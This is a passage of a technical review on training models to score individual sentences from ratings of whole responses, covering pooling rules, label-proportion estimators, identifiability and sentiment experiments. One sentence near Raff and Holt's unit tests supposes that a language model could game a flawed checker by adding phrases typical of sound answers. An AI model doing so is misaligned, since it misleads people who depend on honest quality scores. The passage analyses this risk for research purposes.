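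To relate them, write α − sᵢ as (α − s̄) + (s̄ − sᵢ) and square it. The cross terms 2(α − s̄)(s̄ − sᵢ) add up to zero, because deviations from a mean always do. This leaves

L(copied) = L(bag) + ((s₁ − s̄)² + … + (sₖ − s̄)²)/k.

Copying the response's rating to every sentence adds a term to the bag loss, equal to the variance of the sentence scores within the response. This term pushes the sentences of one response towards the same score.

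Suppose the label of the Danube answer is 2/3, the true share of sound sentences, and the model's scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. The bag loss is 0.010, the variance is 0.016, and the copied-label loss is their sum, 0.026. The gradient of the copied-label loss is 2(sᵢ − α)/k, or 0.16, −0.04 and 0.09. Training on this loss raises the score of the false sentence about Prague, because 0.6 is below 2/3, and lowers the scores of both true sentences. The bag loss has a gradient of 0.07 for each sentence, so it lowers all three scores equally. The correct scores of 1, 0 and 1 give a bag loss of 0 but a copied-label loss of 0.22. The copied-label loss reaches zero only if every sentence scores 2/3.

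Javanmard, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Aggregate responses*, found this relation while studying data that companies aggregate for privacy. Their printed formula for the penalty has the wrong constant. It sums the squared differences between all ordered pairs of scores in each bag and divides by k, but their own definitions require dividing by 2mk² for m bags of k scores. For a single response of three sentences, the printed penalty is six times too large. Their later results don't depend on the error. They also prove that the copied-label loss is never smaller than the bag loss if the loss is convex in the prediction, as cross-entropy is.

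### When the penalty helps

A model with little data may find differences between sentences that are only noise, and a penalty on differences limits this. The price is that it also suppresses real differences. Javanmard and colleagues calculated the trade-off for linear regression with random bags. In their model, an item's label is a weighted sum of its features plus noise of variance σ². The true weights have squared length 1, so a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1. The error of a trained model splits into squared bias, which remains even if one averages over the noise in the labels, and variance, which comes from that noise. With ψ items per feature, the results for large datasets are:

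| Loss | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Bag loss | 0 | σ²/(ψ/k − 1) |
| Copied-label loss | (1 − 1/k)(1 + (2 − ψ)/(k(ψ − 1))) | σ²/(k(ψ − 1)) |

For bags of 5 and 20 items per feature, the bag loss has no bias and a variance of σ²/(4 − 1) = σ²/3. Copying has a squared bias of 0.8 × (1 − 18/95) = 0.648 and a variance of only σ²/95. Copying therefore has the lower error if

0.648 + σ²/95 < σ²/3,

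which means σ² > 2.01, or a signal-to-noise ratio 1/σ² below 0.498. (The sentence that introduces this result in the paper has the direction reversed, but the formula agrees with the calculation.)

Under these conditions, copying the response's rating to every sentence would give the lower error only if the ratings were very noisy. The two methods have equal error when the noise in the ratings has twice the variance of the real differences between responses. At that noise level, two independent raters' scores for the same responses would correlate at only about 1/3, and both methods have an error of 0.67, not much better than always predicting zero.

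A small dataset is a better reason to copy labels than careless raters are. With 6 items per feature instead of 20, copying does better at any signal-to-noise ratio below 7.4, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.88 between two raters. The bag loss gets only one equation per response, so it becomes unstable when there are barely more responses than features. These thresholds can't be carried over directly to neural networks, because it is hard to say how many "features" a network has in this sense.

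The bias is also less harmful than it looks if only the ranking of sentences matters, as it does for AUC-ROC, because most of the bias is shrinkage. Copying learns weights about 1/k as large as the true ones, and multiplying them all by k wouldn't change the ranking. With σ² = 1, copying has twice the error of the bag loss (0.66 against 0.33), but its predictions correlate with the true values almost as well (0.82 against 0.87). These correlations follow from the model of Javanmard and colleagues, who don't report them.

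They also suggest a compromise that adds the variance penalty to the bag loss with a weight ρ between 0 and 1. They tried it with a neural network on Boston house prices. The best ρ was 0 for bags of 80, 1 for bags of 240, and somewhere between for intermediate sizes. This fits the theory, since bigger bags leave fewer labels. But the dataset has only 506 entries, so bags of 240 leave at most two labels. That makes the experiment a poor guide to training on thousands of rated responses.

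### What a copied label measures

The shrinkage has a simple cause. If bags are random, a sentence's copied label is made up of one part its own label and k − 1 parts the labels of unrelated sentences. Let p be the share of sound sentences in the whole dataset. A sentence whose true label is y then gets copies that average

y/k + (k − 1)p/k.

With k = 5 and p = 0.8, the ratings copied to true sentences average 0.84, and those copied to false sentences average 0.64. The difference is only 1/k, but true sentences still average higher, so a model with enough data will rank the sentences correctly. The same holds under the minimum rule if the sentences are independent, because a true sentence is in a sound response with probability p^(k−1), here 0.41, and a false sentence never is.

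Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Easy Learning from Label Proportions*, turn this formula around to undo the dilution. Their method, EasyLLP, gives every item in a bag the corrected label

ỹ = kα − (k − 1)p = k(α − p) + p.

On average, ỹ is 1 for true sentences and 0 for false ones, since 5 × (0.84 − 0.8) + 0.8 = 1 and 5 × (0.64 − 0.8) + 0.8 = 0. For a single response, it can be far from either. If three of five sentences are sound, α is 0.6 and

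ỹ = 5 × (0.6 − 0.8) + 0.8 = −0.2.

All five sentences get −0.2, including the three true ones. In a fully sound response, every sentence gets 1.8. These values are meaningful only when averaged over many responses.

The corrected labels also become more extreme as responses get longer. The variance of α is p(1 − p)/k, and the correction multiplies α by k, so the variance of ỹ is kp(1 − p). With p = 0.8, this is 0.8 for five sentences and 3.2 for twenty, compared with 0.16 for real sentence labels. An earlier version of the method in the same paper drew a random 0 or 1 for each item, with probability α of drawing 1, and then corrected that draw, which made the variance grow with k².

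Negative labels cause a further problem with cross-entropy. For ỹ = −0.2, the loss is

0.2 log s − 1.2 log(1 − s),

which falls without limit as s approaches 0. Unless other responses prevent it, a flexible model can keep lowering its loss by scoring every sentence in such a response near zero.

### Estimates that stay stable in long responses

Two later methods remove the growth in variance. The method in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues, 2025) works for squared error, and *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (Applebaum, Dick and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to almost any loss.

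When labels are 0 or 1, every loss is a straight line in the label:

ℓ(s, y) = ℓ(s, 0) + y·g(s), where g(s) = ℓ(s, 1) − ℓ(s, 0).

If we replace y with EasyLLP's corrected label and average over the response, the result includes the term k(α − p)ḡ, where ḡ is the average of g over the response's sentences. The difference α − p is typically about √(p(1 − p)/k) in size, so k(α − p) grows like √k and the variance grows like k.

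Applebaum and colleagues subtract G, the average of ḡ over the whole dataset, from ḡ, which gives k(α − p)(ḡ − G). This doesn't change the expected loss, because α − p is zero on average. But in random bags, α − p and ḡ − G both shrink like 1/√k, so their product shrinks like 1/k, which cancels the factor k. In effect, training now favors above-average scores in responses with above-average labels. Estimating G requires only the model's scores, not labels.

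In a small simulation by Busa-Fekete and colleagues, the variance of their estimate stayed at about 0.034 until bags reached 256 items, when it rose to 0.055, while EasyLLP's variance grew in proportion to bag size. They show theoretically that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly with the bag size k, compared with k² for EasyLLP. They also trained classifiers on handwritten digits, photographs, particle physics data and census records, using bags of up to 512 items. Their method was the most accurate at every bag size, and its lead was largest after a few passes through the data.

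Applebaum and colleagues found less one-sided results. Measured by log loss, the plain bag loss on averages was consistently the best method for smaller bags, while their own estimator was better for larger ones, except on the digits. They left bags of fewer than 16 items out of the main comparison because they are interested in advertising, where one label may cover a whole campaign. For responses of ten or twenty sentences, the plain bag loss is probably the better of the two, even before considering whether sentences behave like random items.

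### Sentences keep company

EasyLLP and both later estimators assume that bags are random groups of independent items. Chauhan and colleagues assumed this too in their experiments with text, and made it true by shuffling their documents into new bags before every pass through the data. Each pass therefore trained the model on new proportions for the same documents. Applebaum and colleagues keep their bags fixed because such reshuffling leaks information about the labels. Reshuffling isn't possible with rated responses, since nobody has rated the new groups of sentences it would create.

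The sentences of a response share a topic and an author, and often an error too. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) describes how an early false claim can lead a model to make more false claims, some of which the same model can recognise as wrong. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) tested this by altering earlier items in long answers. Adding errors reduced the next item's chance of being correct by more than correcting errors increased it.

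Errors can also cluster without causing each other. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that errors in long summaries tend to come near the end. One possible reason is that a model uses its most reliable knowledge first and must fill a longer answer with less reliable details, an explanation that *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) calls facts exhaustion.

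Now p varies from sentence to sentence, so the labels copied to a sentence depend on how often the sentences around it are true. Suppose each response has five sentences, and a true sentence tends to appear where, on average, 60% of the other sentences are true. The labels copied to it average 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. If a false sentence tends to appear where 90% of the others are true, its copied labels average 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The false sentence gets the higher score, and more data of the same kind won't change that.

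A false sentence scores higher than a true one whenever the share of true sentences among the others in its responses is higher by more than 1/(k − 1), where k is the number of sentences per response. That is 25 percentage points for five sentences and 11 for ten. Differences of this size seem common. A true statement about an obscure village may usually appear in answers that get everything else wrong, while a popular misconception about a famous city may appear in otherwise accurate answers.

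EasyLLP magnifies the mistake because it uses one p for the whole dataset. With p = 0.8, the true sentence's corrected labels average 0.2 and the false sentence's average 0.4. The squared-error estimator of Busa-Fekete and colleagues has a related weakness because it infers the typical error on one item from k times the variance of the average error in a bag, which is right only if errors within a bag are uncorrelated. If their correlation is c, the result is too large by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)c, which is 3.7 for ten sentences and a correlation of 0.3. Training then mainly fits what a response's sentences have in common and gives relatively little weight to the differences between them.

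The plain bag loss is less vulnerable. If the chance that a sentence is true depends only on the model's input when scoring it, then the expected average label of a response is the average of its sentences' chances, however the sentences were grouped. The correct scores therefore give the lowest expected loss for any grouping, although other scores may do equally well.

Ma and colleagues compared these methods on photographs of ten kinds of objects, once with random bags and once with bags of similar-looking images. The table gives the accuracy on single images, averaged over bag sizes from 16 to 128. Guessing would give 10%.

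| Method | Random bags | Bags of similar images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bag loss on averages | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| EasyLLP | 29.4% | 10.9% |
| Estimator of Applebaum and colleagues | 34.9% | 10.9% |
| EasyLLP, absolute value of the loss | 45.9% | 25.8% |
| Estimator of Applebaum and colleagues, absolute value of the loss | 47.3% | 25.5% |

Grouping similar images helped the plain loss. According to *Learning from Aggregated Data* (2023), one reason is that a label for a group of similar items is more informative about each item. The other two methods did badly even with random bags, partly because their losses can become negative, as in the cross-entropy example above. Taking the absolute value of the loss reduces that problem, but their accuracy still falls by about 20 points when the bags aren't random, so the grouping itself also lowers accuracy.

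*Evaluating LLP Methods* (Franco, Comarela and Crovella, 2023) varied the dependence more systematically, comparing five algorithms on 72 datasets in which an item's bag depended on its content, its label, both or neither. No algorithm was best on every dataset. When bags depended on both content and labels, as responses do, a neural network with the plain bag loss usually performed best. But each dataset had only five or ten bags, whereas a collection of rated responses has thousands of small ones.

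The plain loss can also fail on naturally grouped data. Ma and colleagues grouped images of blood cells by patient and trained models to recognise 13 cell types. Macro-F₁, which gives rare types the same weight as common ones, was 29% with the plain loss and 70% with their own method.

Their method also matches the labels of pairs and larger sets of items. If two of the three sentences in the Danube answer are sound, one of the three possible pairs consists of two sound sentences. The model's estimate of this share is the average of sᵢsⱼ over all pairs. The correct scores of 1, 0 and 1 give the correct share of 1/3, but a score of 2/3 for every sentence gives 4/9. Matching pairs therefore pushes the scores in a response apart, while copying the response's rating to every sentence pushes them together.

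Multiplying sᵢ by sⱼ assumes that, given the content of the two sentences, their errors are independent. If a chatbot has confused two rivers, several sentences will be wrong for the same reason, and the product will underestimate how often they are wrong together. Ma and colleagues describe a similar problem with blood cells, where unobserved traits of a donor affect many cells at once, but they don't solve it.

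## Why can a model predict the ratings well and still misjudge the sentences?

A bag loss measures only the error in the predicted rating, so training can't correct wrong sentence scores that happen to produce the right rating. Such scores have four main causes. Raters may not follow the rule that the pooling function assumes, several sets of sentence scores may fit the ratings equally well, errors on single sentences may average out, and the model may learn to rely on one sentence per response and give the others little weight.

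### Raters who follow a different rule

A response can get a low rating for a fault that isn't in any one sentence. Suppose someone asks for the course of the Danube and gets three true sentences that never mention Vienna, Budapest or Belgrade. A rater who expected these cities marks the answer 0. Under the minimum rule, a 0 means that at least one sentence is faulty, so training lowers the score of a true sentence. The order of sentences can cause the same problem. "Drain the pasta. Boil it for ten minutes." contains two sensible instructions that are useless in that order. Tone and contradictions can also belong to the response as a whole.

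Even when every fault sits in a particular sentence, the overall rating may be neither the minimum nor the average of the sentence scores. Reviewers of translations often use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which scores a translation by a weighted count of its errors. Suppose a serious error deducts 5 points and a minor one deducts 1. A ten-sentence translation with one serious error loses 5 points, while another of the same length with one minor error in each of four sentences loses 4, so it rates higher. If a sentence scores 0 when it has any error and 1 otherwise, the minimum rule gives both translations 0. The average rule gives 0.9 to the translation with the serious error and 0.6 to the other, which reverses their order.

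MQM sets its weights in advance, so it doesn't show how people arrive at a single overall grade. Makhija and colleagues cite Amplayo and colleagues (2022) as evidence that judging sentences is more reliable than judging whole responses. But that work proposes an automatic metric, which matches a text's sentences with those of a reference, so it doesn't show how people combine their impressions either.

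Preference data shows a "prefix bias", in which the opening of a response sways raters more than the rest. This suggests that a sentence's position also affects how much it influences the rating. A rater who skims the end may mark a response sound although its last sentence is false. This mistake is serious because a "sound" label counts as evidence that every sentence in the response is sound, and errors in long summaries tend to come near the end.

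A wrong pooling rule sometimes makes a model predict the ratings badly too. Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, made bags of ten handwritten digits whose labels depended on combinations, such as a 1 without a 7. Three methods that score each image separately and pool the scores without learned weights predicted even the bag labels badly, with a macro-F₁ between 0.23 and 0.36. A network that saw all ten images together reached 0.77. If a model that reads whole responses predicts new ratings much better than a pooled model does, the pooling rule may be wrong, or scoring each sentence may require more context.

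The easiest remedy is probably to ask raters a narrower question. Asking "Is every statement in this answer true?" should give ratings much closer to the minimum of the sentence scores than asking "Is this a good answer?", and a separate question can cover omissions.

### Ratings that fit more than one culprit

Suppose every answer that wrongly says the Danube flows through Prague also ends with "I hope this helps!", and no other answer ends that way. Raters give all these answers a 0. A model can fit the ratings perfectly by scoring the Prague sentence 0, the closing phrase 0, or both, and more answers of the same kind won't distinguish between these possibilities.

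Sabato and Tishby (2011) describe the extreme case in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*. If every bag contains both a positive and a negative instance, every bag is positive, so the labels give no information about which instances are which. They conclude that it is not generally possible to learn accurate instance labels from bag labels.

When the ratings don't determine which sentence is at fault, the result depends on the pooling function and the starting scores. With the product, if the Prague sentence and the closing phrase both start at 0.5 and the other sentences at 1, training pushes both down with the same strength of 0.67, so the harmless phrase ends up with as low a score as the false claim. With the minimum, training lowers only the score of whichever of the two starts lower.

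A single sound answer that ends with the phrase would show that the phrase is harmless. Suppose the phrase occurs in one of every 500 sound answers. A training set with 1,000 sound answers then has a 14% chance (0.998^1000) of containing no such example, and with 10,000 sound answers the chance is practically zero. A faulty answer that mentions Prague without the phrase helps less, because it can show that the Prague sentence is false but not that the phrase is harmless.

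Developers can check for this problem by training several models from different random starting points. If the models predict similar ratings but give a sentence different scores, the ratings probably don't determine that sentence's score. Similar scores are weaker evidence that the score is right, because all the models may share a bias, as they would with the product in this example. A more direct check is to delete the suspicious sentence and ask the rater to judge the response again.

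### Small losses that hide large errors

When labels are averages, errors on single sentences can average out. Singh, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Label Proportions and Covariate-shifted Instances*, illustrate this with a model that ignores its input. Suppose each sentence has a quality between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely and each sentence independent of the others. The model always predicts 1/2. Its expected squared error on a sentence is

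∫₀¹ (y − 1/2)² dy = 1/12.

A response's label is the average of k such values. Averaging k independent values divides the variance by k, so the expected squared error on a response is 1/(12k). For ten sentences, this is 0.0083, compared with 0.083 for a single sentence. The model's typical error is therefore 0.09 on a response's rating and 0.29 on a sentence's quality, and it can't rank any two sentences.

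This model's bag loss is no lower than that of the best constant prediction, so a developer can detect the problem by comparing the two. But a model that reads the whole response can pass that check and still misjudge the sentences. Suppose it predicts the average of every response exactly and gives that number to each sentence in the response. Its bag loss is zero, but its error on sentences is (1/12)(1 − 1/k) for responses of k sentences. With ten sentences, the error is 0.075, which is 90% of the error from always predicting 1/2.

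Singh and colleagues also prove a limit on the gap for models that score each instance separately. Given enough random bags of independent instances, the squared error on instances is at most 16k times the bag loss, except for models whose instance error is already very small. For ten sentences, the factor is 160, so a bag loss of 0.001 guarantees only that the sentence error is at most 0.16. Always predicting 1/2 in the example gives a smaller error than that. To guarantee a sentence error of 0.01, the bag loss would have to fall to about 0.00006. A better proof might reduce the 16, but the example shows that the factor must grow with k.

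Peng and Zhang propose a loss for the minimum rule that estimates the error on sentences directly from the ratings. Translated into soundness scores, it is

mean of ℓ(s, 0) over all sentences + p × mean of [ℓ(s, 1) − ℓ(s, 0)] over the sentences of sound responses,

where p is the share of sound sentences in the whole dataset. The mean over all sentences treats every sentence as faulty. The other part corrects this for the sound ones, using the sentences of sound responses as a sample of them. With p = 0.8 and squared error, perfect scores give 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. Always predicting 1/2 gives 0.25 + 0 = 0.25, which is its true error on labels of 0 and 1, so a constant prediction no longer looks good.

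The estimate needs a value for p, and it assumes that true sentences in faulty responses resemble those in sound ones. This assumption is doubtful for real text, as the example of the obscure village showed. Peng and Zhang report results close to those from training on instance labels, but they built their bags by sampling images and newsgroup posts in a way that made the assumption hold. The estimate fell far below zero with cross-entropy, a problem EasyLLP also has, so they used squared error instead.

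### Training that settles on one sentence

Minimum pooling sends the whole gradient to one sentence, which according to Jia and colleagues can make training unstable and hurt performance on new data. That sentence may be the wrong one, as when minimum pooling picked the Black Sea sentence instead of the one about Prague. Even a correct choice can leave another error undetected.

Suppose the Danube answer ends with "It empties into the Baltic Sea", and the model scores the three sentences 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8. Training with the minimum lowers only the score of the Prague sentence. The loss approaches zero as that score does, and the Baltic sentence stays at 0.8. Training with the product helps only at first, when the gradient is 0.34 on the Baltic sentence and 0.92 on the Prague sentence, because the 0.34 shrinks to zero along with the Prague score. The Baltic sentence then gets a low score only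 if it also appears in faulty answers without a more obvious error.

One possible remedy is to drop, during training, the few instances that currently matter most. Zhu reports in *How Effective Can Dropout Be in Multiple Instance Learning?* that this typically improves performance. It would help in this example because, with the Prague sentence dropped, the Baltic sentence has the lowest score and gets a gradient of 5. But in the original Danube answer, Prague is the only error, so dropping it leaves two true sentences with a label of 0, and training then lowers the score of one of them. The method therefore seems better suited to bags with many positive instances than to responses with a single mistake.

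The main obstacle isn't always that too few sentences receive a gradient. On the summary dataset where Makhija and colleagues compared pooling functions, the AUC-ROC for sentences was 0.478 with the minimum, 0.463 with the generalised mean and 0.449 with the product. All three are worse than random guessing, and spreading the gradient over more sentences didn't help.

### Better on passages, worse on sentences

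An experiment by Makhija and colleagues suggests that the best model for whole texts can differ from the best model for sentences. They used FiRA, their search dataset with relevance grades from 0 to 4. They trained one model on sentence grades and another, the "response-level" model, on whole passages. The response-level model then scored each sentence as if it were a short passage. They trained a third model with the bag loss. The table gives the mean absolute error, with the standard deviation over ten runs.

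| Training | Error on passages | Error on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence grades | 0.375 ± 0.090 | 0.283 ± 0.072 |
| Whole passages | 0.320 ± 0.042 | 0.319 ± 0.047 |
| Bag loss | 0.326 ± 0.021 | 0.304 ± 0.007 |

The model trained on sentence grades was the best on sentences but the worst on passages. Someone who chose the model with the lowest error on passages would have picked the worst one on sentences.

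The differences on FiRA are small compared with the variation between runs. The gap between the model trained on sentence grades and the one trained on whole passages is about 1.8 standard errors on passages and 1.3 on sentences, so FiRA alone is weak evidence. But a second search dataset, MultiSpanQA, has a similar pattern, with a clearer gap on sentences. There, the model trained on whole passages had a higher AUC-ROC on passages (0.681 against 0.653) and a much lower one on sentences (0.583 against 0.729).

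Part of the reason may be that a passage's score is the maximum of its sentence scores. If a model scores five irrelevant sentences with small random errors, the highest of the five scores will usually be too high. Errors that are harmless for individual sentences can therefore make the passage's score too high. A model trained on passage ratings learns to avoid such overestimates, even if that makes its scores for ordinary sentences less accurate.

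### What learning theory guarantees

Theorists usually study these questions using PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A class of models is PAC-learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, has a high probability of finding a model whose error is close to the lowest possible.

Blum and Kalai (1998) studied bags whose instances are all independent draws from one distribution. Suppose we take one random sentence from each response and give it the response's label. A false sentence always gets a 0, which is correct, but a true sentence also gets a 0 if another sentence in the response is false. With five sentences per response and 90% of all sentences true, this happens to 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of true sentences. The noise affects only true sentences, and all of them equally. Blum and Kalai showed that any class of models that can be learned efficiently from labels with this kind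 of noise can also be learned efficiently from bags.

Sabato and Tishby object that independence is implausible in most applications, since a bag usually describes an object with internal structure. They allow any dependence between instances and show that the number of bags needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the largest bag, so going from 10 to 100 sentences per response only doubles the relevant term. But this guarantee covers only the labels of bags. Without independence, there can be no general guarantee for single sentences, as they show with an example in which every bag contains both kinds of instance.

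Even with enough data, a computer may still be unable to find the right model in reasonable time. One example is the axis-parallel rectangle, the kind of model that Dietterich and colleagues used for musk molecules. Sabato and Tishby cite a 1998 proof that no algorithm can learn these rectangles from arbitrary bags efficiently as both the bag size and the number of features grow, unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

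Sabato and Tishby also describe a way to turn an ordinary learning algorithm into one for bags, if it can handle one-sided errors. *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time* (2017) objects that no such algorithms are known even for simple classes of models. This objection seems stronger against Sabato and Tishby's method than against Blum and Kalai's, where the errors are purely random. The 2017 paper offers efficient algorithms for two specific classes, linear boundaries with a margin and two-layer neural networks, and allows dependent instances. The guarantees for these algorithms also cover only the labeling of future bags.

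### Harmless sentences that change the verdict

Under the minimum rule, adding a sentence can lower a response's score or leave it unchanged, but never raise it, so a harmless sentence can't repair a faulty response. Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, tested whether popular models follow this rule. They created artificial datasets that encourage a model to break it, and called them "algorithmic unit tests" after the small checks programmers write for software.

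Their main test, translated into text, uses training data in which every sound answer contains a harmless phrase such as "Here is a short summary" and no faulty answer does. Every faulty answer contains at least one recognisably false sentence. A model can learn to recognise false sentences, or it can learn the easier rule that an answer without the phrase is faulty. In the test data, the phrase appears only in faulty answers. This doesn't affect a model that detects false sentences, but a model that relies on the phrase rates faulty answers as sound and sound answers as faulty, so its AUC-ROC falls below 0.5.

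Raff and Holt used random vectors in place of sentences, with 100,000 bags for training and 10,000 for testing. Four widely used kinds of neural network, including the attention pooling of 2018 and a transformer, had an AUC-ROC of 1.000 in training and 0.000 in the test. Raff and Holt also list a fifth network as failing, although by their own criterion a model fails only if it does better than guessing in training, and this one did not (0.495). mi-Net, which takes the maximum over instance scores, and CausalMIL, which infers a label for each instance, both scored 1.000 in the test.

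Raff and Holt note that attackers can exploit this weakness by adding irrelevant content to malicious files to evade detection. These "good word" attacks have worked against commercial antivirus software. A language model trained to score well with a flawed checker might similarly learn to add phrases that usually accompany sound answers.

A model that fails the test breaks the rule, but passing doesn't prove that a model follows it. An older method that copies the bag's label to every instance passed with a score of 0.998, although it ignores the structure of bags. The tests also measure only predictions for bags, so they can't show whether the instance scores are right.

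In two further tests, a bag is positive only if it contains two different kinds of instance, much as a response can be faulty because two of its sentences don't fit together. In one, mi-Net fell from 0.999 in training to 0.000, while attention pooling scored 1.000. In the other, the test data include negative bags with 35 to 40 instances of one kind, compared with one or two in training. Attention pooling scored 0.477 on this test, slightly worse than guessing. None of the networks did well on all three tests, so a developer has to decide which rule the ratings follow before choosing a model.

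### Reading attention weights as sentence scores

*Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* suggested that high attention weights should "ideally" go to the positive instances. According to *Weakly-Supervised Residual Evidential Learning for Multi-Instance Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), later work has often treated these weights as reliable estimates of instance labels. Jang and Kwon give good reason to doubt that the weights are reliable. Using handwritten digits again, they measured how well six methods predicted the labels of bags and of single images.

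| Method | AUC-ROC on bags | AUC-ROC on images |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling (2018) | 0.952 | 0.732 |
| Loss-based attention | 0.957 | 0.795 |
| Self-attention pooling | 0.955 | 0.546 |
| Transformer | 0.962 | 0.537 |
| Additive pooling | 0.918 | 0.809 |
| Conjunctive pooling | 0.946 | 0.952 |

The transformer was the best method on bags and the worst on images, where it barely beat guessing. Conjunctive pooling, which multiplies each instance's score by an attention value, was slightly worse than most other methods on bags but far ahead on images.

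According to Jang and Kwon, a model can misjudge sentences when an instance's score depends on the other instances in the bag, which should affect only that instance's weight. Attention pooling has this problem because it classifies a mixture of all the instances. Additive pooling has it too, because it multiplies each instance's features by its weight before scoring them, which lets the other instances influence the score.

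They also present a proof that conjunctive pooling can learn instance labels even when instances depend on each other. The proof can't be correct in general, because Sabato and Tishby give a counterexample. Every bag in it is positive, so a model can trivially learn the bag labels, but it can't learn to distinguish the two kinds of instance with any pooling function. One step of the proof treats the loss of a weighted average as equal to the weighted average of the losses. For a model that always predicts 1/2, the first is 1/(12k) and the second is 1/12. The experimental result still stands, but only for artificial bags of digits.

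Jang and Kwon tested the condition on time series of web traffic, measuring how highly each model ranked the moments that mattered (1 is a perfect ranking). Conjunctive pooling without information about position scored 0.676. Adding a recurrent network, which carries information from earlier moments forward, lowered this to 0.523 when its output fed the scores and raised it to 0.714 when its output fed only the attention weights. The condition creates a difficulty for text, because a model can't judge "It flows through Prague" unless its input identifies the river. A possible compromise is to give the scorer the question and replace pronouns with the names they stand for, while withholding the rest of the response.

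## Has this worked with reviews and essays rated by people?

Much of the evidence so far comes from artificial bags of digits, photographs or random vectors. Customer reviews are a more natural test, because reviewers give one star rating to a text that often mixes praise and complaints. A model can learn from hundreds of thousands of these ratings, and researchers can check its sentence scores by asking people to label the sentences in a few reviews.

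### Similar sentences, similar scores

Kotzias, Denil and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Multi-Instance Transfer Learning*, assumed that a review's rating is the average of its sentences' sentiment, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. They also assumed that similar sentences have similar sentiment. A neural network trained on review ratings turned each sentence into a vector x of 24 numbers, and a logistic regression turned the vector into a score s. Training minimised

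∑ W(i, j)(sᵢ − sⱼ)² over all pairs of sentences + λ ∑ (average sentence score − rating)² over all reviews,

where W(i, j) = e^(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²) measures similarity and λ sets the balance between the two sums. If two vectors are 0.5 apart, W is 0.78, and a difference between their scores is expensive. At a distance of 2, W is only 0.02, so the scores can differ almost freely.

The similarity penalty alone would give every sentence the same score. Combined with the ratings, it lets the rating of one review affect sentence scores in another. If "The acting was superb" appears in a negative review, similar sentences in positive reviews raise its score, and the rest of the negative review must score lower to keep the average down. The copied-label loss also penalizes differences between scores, but it does so for all sentences in the same review, even if they are dissimilar.

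Kotzias and colleagues trained on 25,000 film reviews from IMDB, each marked only as positive or negative. They then labeled 2,000 sentences by hand and reported results for the half that came from test reviews. Their method classified 85.5% correctly, compared with 84.5% for a tool trained on labeled phrases. A one-point gap on about 1,000 sentences is weak evidence, but the gap grew to 92.6% against 84.7% when each method could skip the 24% of sentences it scored as most neutral. In a test review of a film about Darwin, the method scored the first two sentences and the last one positive and the three in between negative. The average was still positive, in line with the reviewer's rating of 8 out of 10.

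The test sentences were easier to classify than most sentences in reviews. *Sentiment Labelled Sentences* (Kotzias, 2015), released for a later paper on the method, contains 500 positive and 500 negative sentences each from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. The researchers picked sentences with a clear sentiment and tried to leave out neutral ones, which are common in real reviews.

### Which sentences explain the rating?

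A plain average gives "I saw it on a Tuesday" as much influence as "The plot was awful". *Explaining the Stars* (Pappas and Popescu-Belis, 2014) introduced a model that learns a weight for each sentence along with its score. Pappas and Popescu-Belis refined it in *Explicit Document Modeling through Weighted Multiple-Instance Learning* (2017), where one list of coefficients, φ, captures sentiment and another, o, captures importance:

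wᵢ = e^(o·xᵢ) / (e^(o·x₁) + … + e^(o·xₖ))

rating = φ·(w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ) = w₁(φ·x₁) + … + wₖ(φ·xₖ).

The model averages the sentence vectors before predicting, as in attention pooling. But because the prediction is linear, the result equals a weighted average of separate sentence scores φ·xᵢ.

They compared several assumptions on 1,200 reviews sampled from each of five datasets about beer, toys and audiobooks. The weighted model had the lowest error in predicting ratings, although its mean absolute error was only 10% to 15% below that of always guessing the average rating. Copying the rating to every sentence came second on all three beer datasets, between 1.5% and 3.7% behind. On all five datasets, copying also beat a method that attributes each rating to a single sentence, which suggests that star ratings usually reflect several sentences.

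*Human versus Machine Attention in Document Classification* (Pappas and Popescu-Belis, 2016) checked the weights against 7,121 human judgments of the 1,662 sentences in 100 audiobook reviews. Each judge saw a sentence within its review, along with the reviewer's rating of the story, the narrator's performance or the book overall, and chose one of five steps, from "not at all" to "very well", for how well the sentence explained that rating. The model was trained on 50,000 other reviews. On the sentences with the most reliable human labels, the model's step matched the judges' in 60% of cases for performance, 33% for story and 26% for the overall rating, compared with 20% for guessing.

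These figures are weaker evidence than they look. They rise to 71%, 43% and 52% if answers that are off by one step count as correct, but a random guess is within one step 40% of the time if the correct answer is at either end of the scale, and 60% otherwise. Only the result for performance is clearly better than that. Pappas and Popescu-Belis converted a weight w into a step by rounding 4w + 1. The weights in a review add up to 1 and the average review has 17 sentences, so a typical weight is 0.06, which becomes "not at all". The result for performance may therefore mainly show that most sentences in an audiobook review say nothing about the narrator.

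### MILNET and the SPOT dataset

Angelidis and Lapata (2018), in *Multiple Instance Learning Networks for Fine-Grained Sentiment Analysis*, tested the sentence scores themselves. Their network, MILNET, reads each sentence separately and predicts a probability pᵢ(c) for each possible star rating c. A recurrent network then looks across the whole review and gives each sentence an attention weight aᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. The prediction for the review is

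P(c) = a₁p₁(c) + … + aₖpₖ(c),

and training minimises −log P(c) for the rating that the author gave. Neighbouring sentences can therefore change a sentence's weight but not its score, which is the condition that Jang and Kwon later recommended.

Angelidis and Lapata score each sentence by assigning the values −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 to one to five stars and averaging these values, weighted by the predicted probability of each rating. A sentence with a 60% chance of five stars and a 40% chance of three scores 0.6. In the "gated" version, they multiply this score by the sentence's attention weight, which moves the scores of unimportant sentences towards 0 (neutral).

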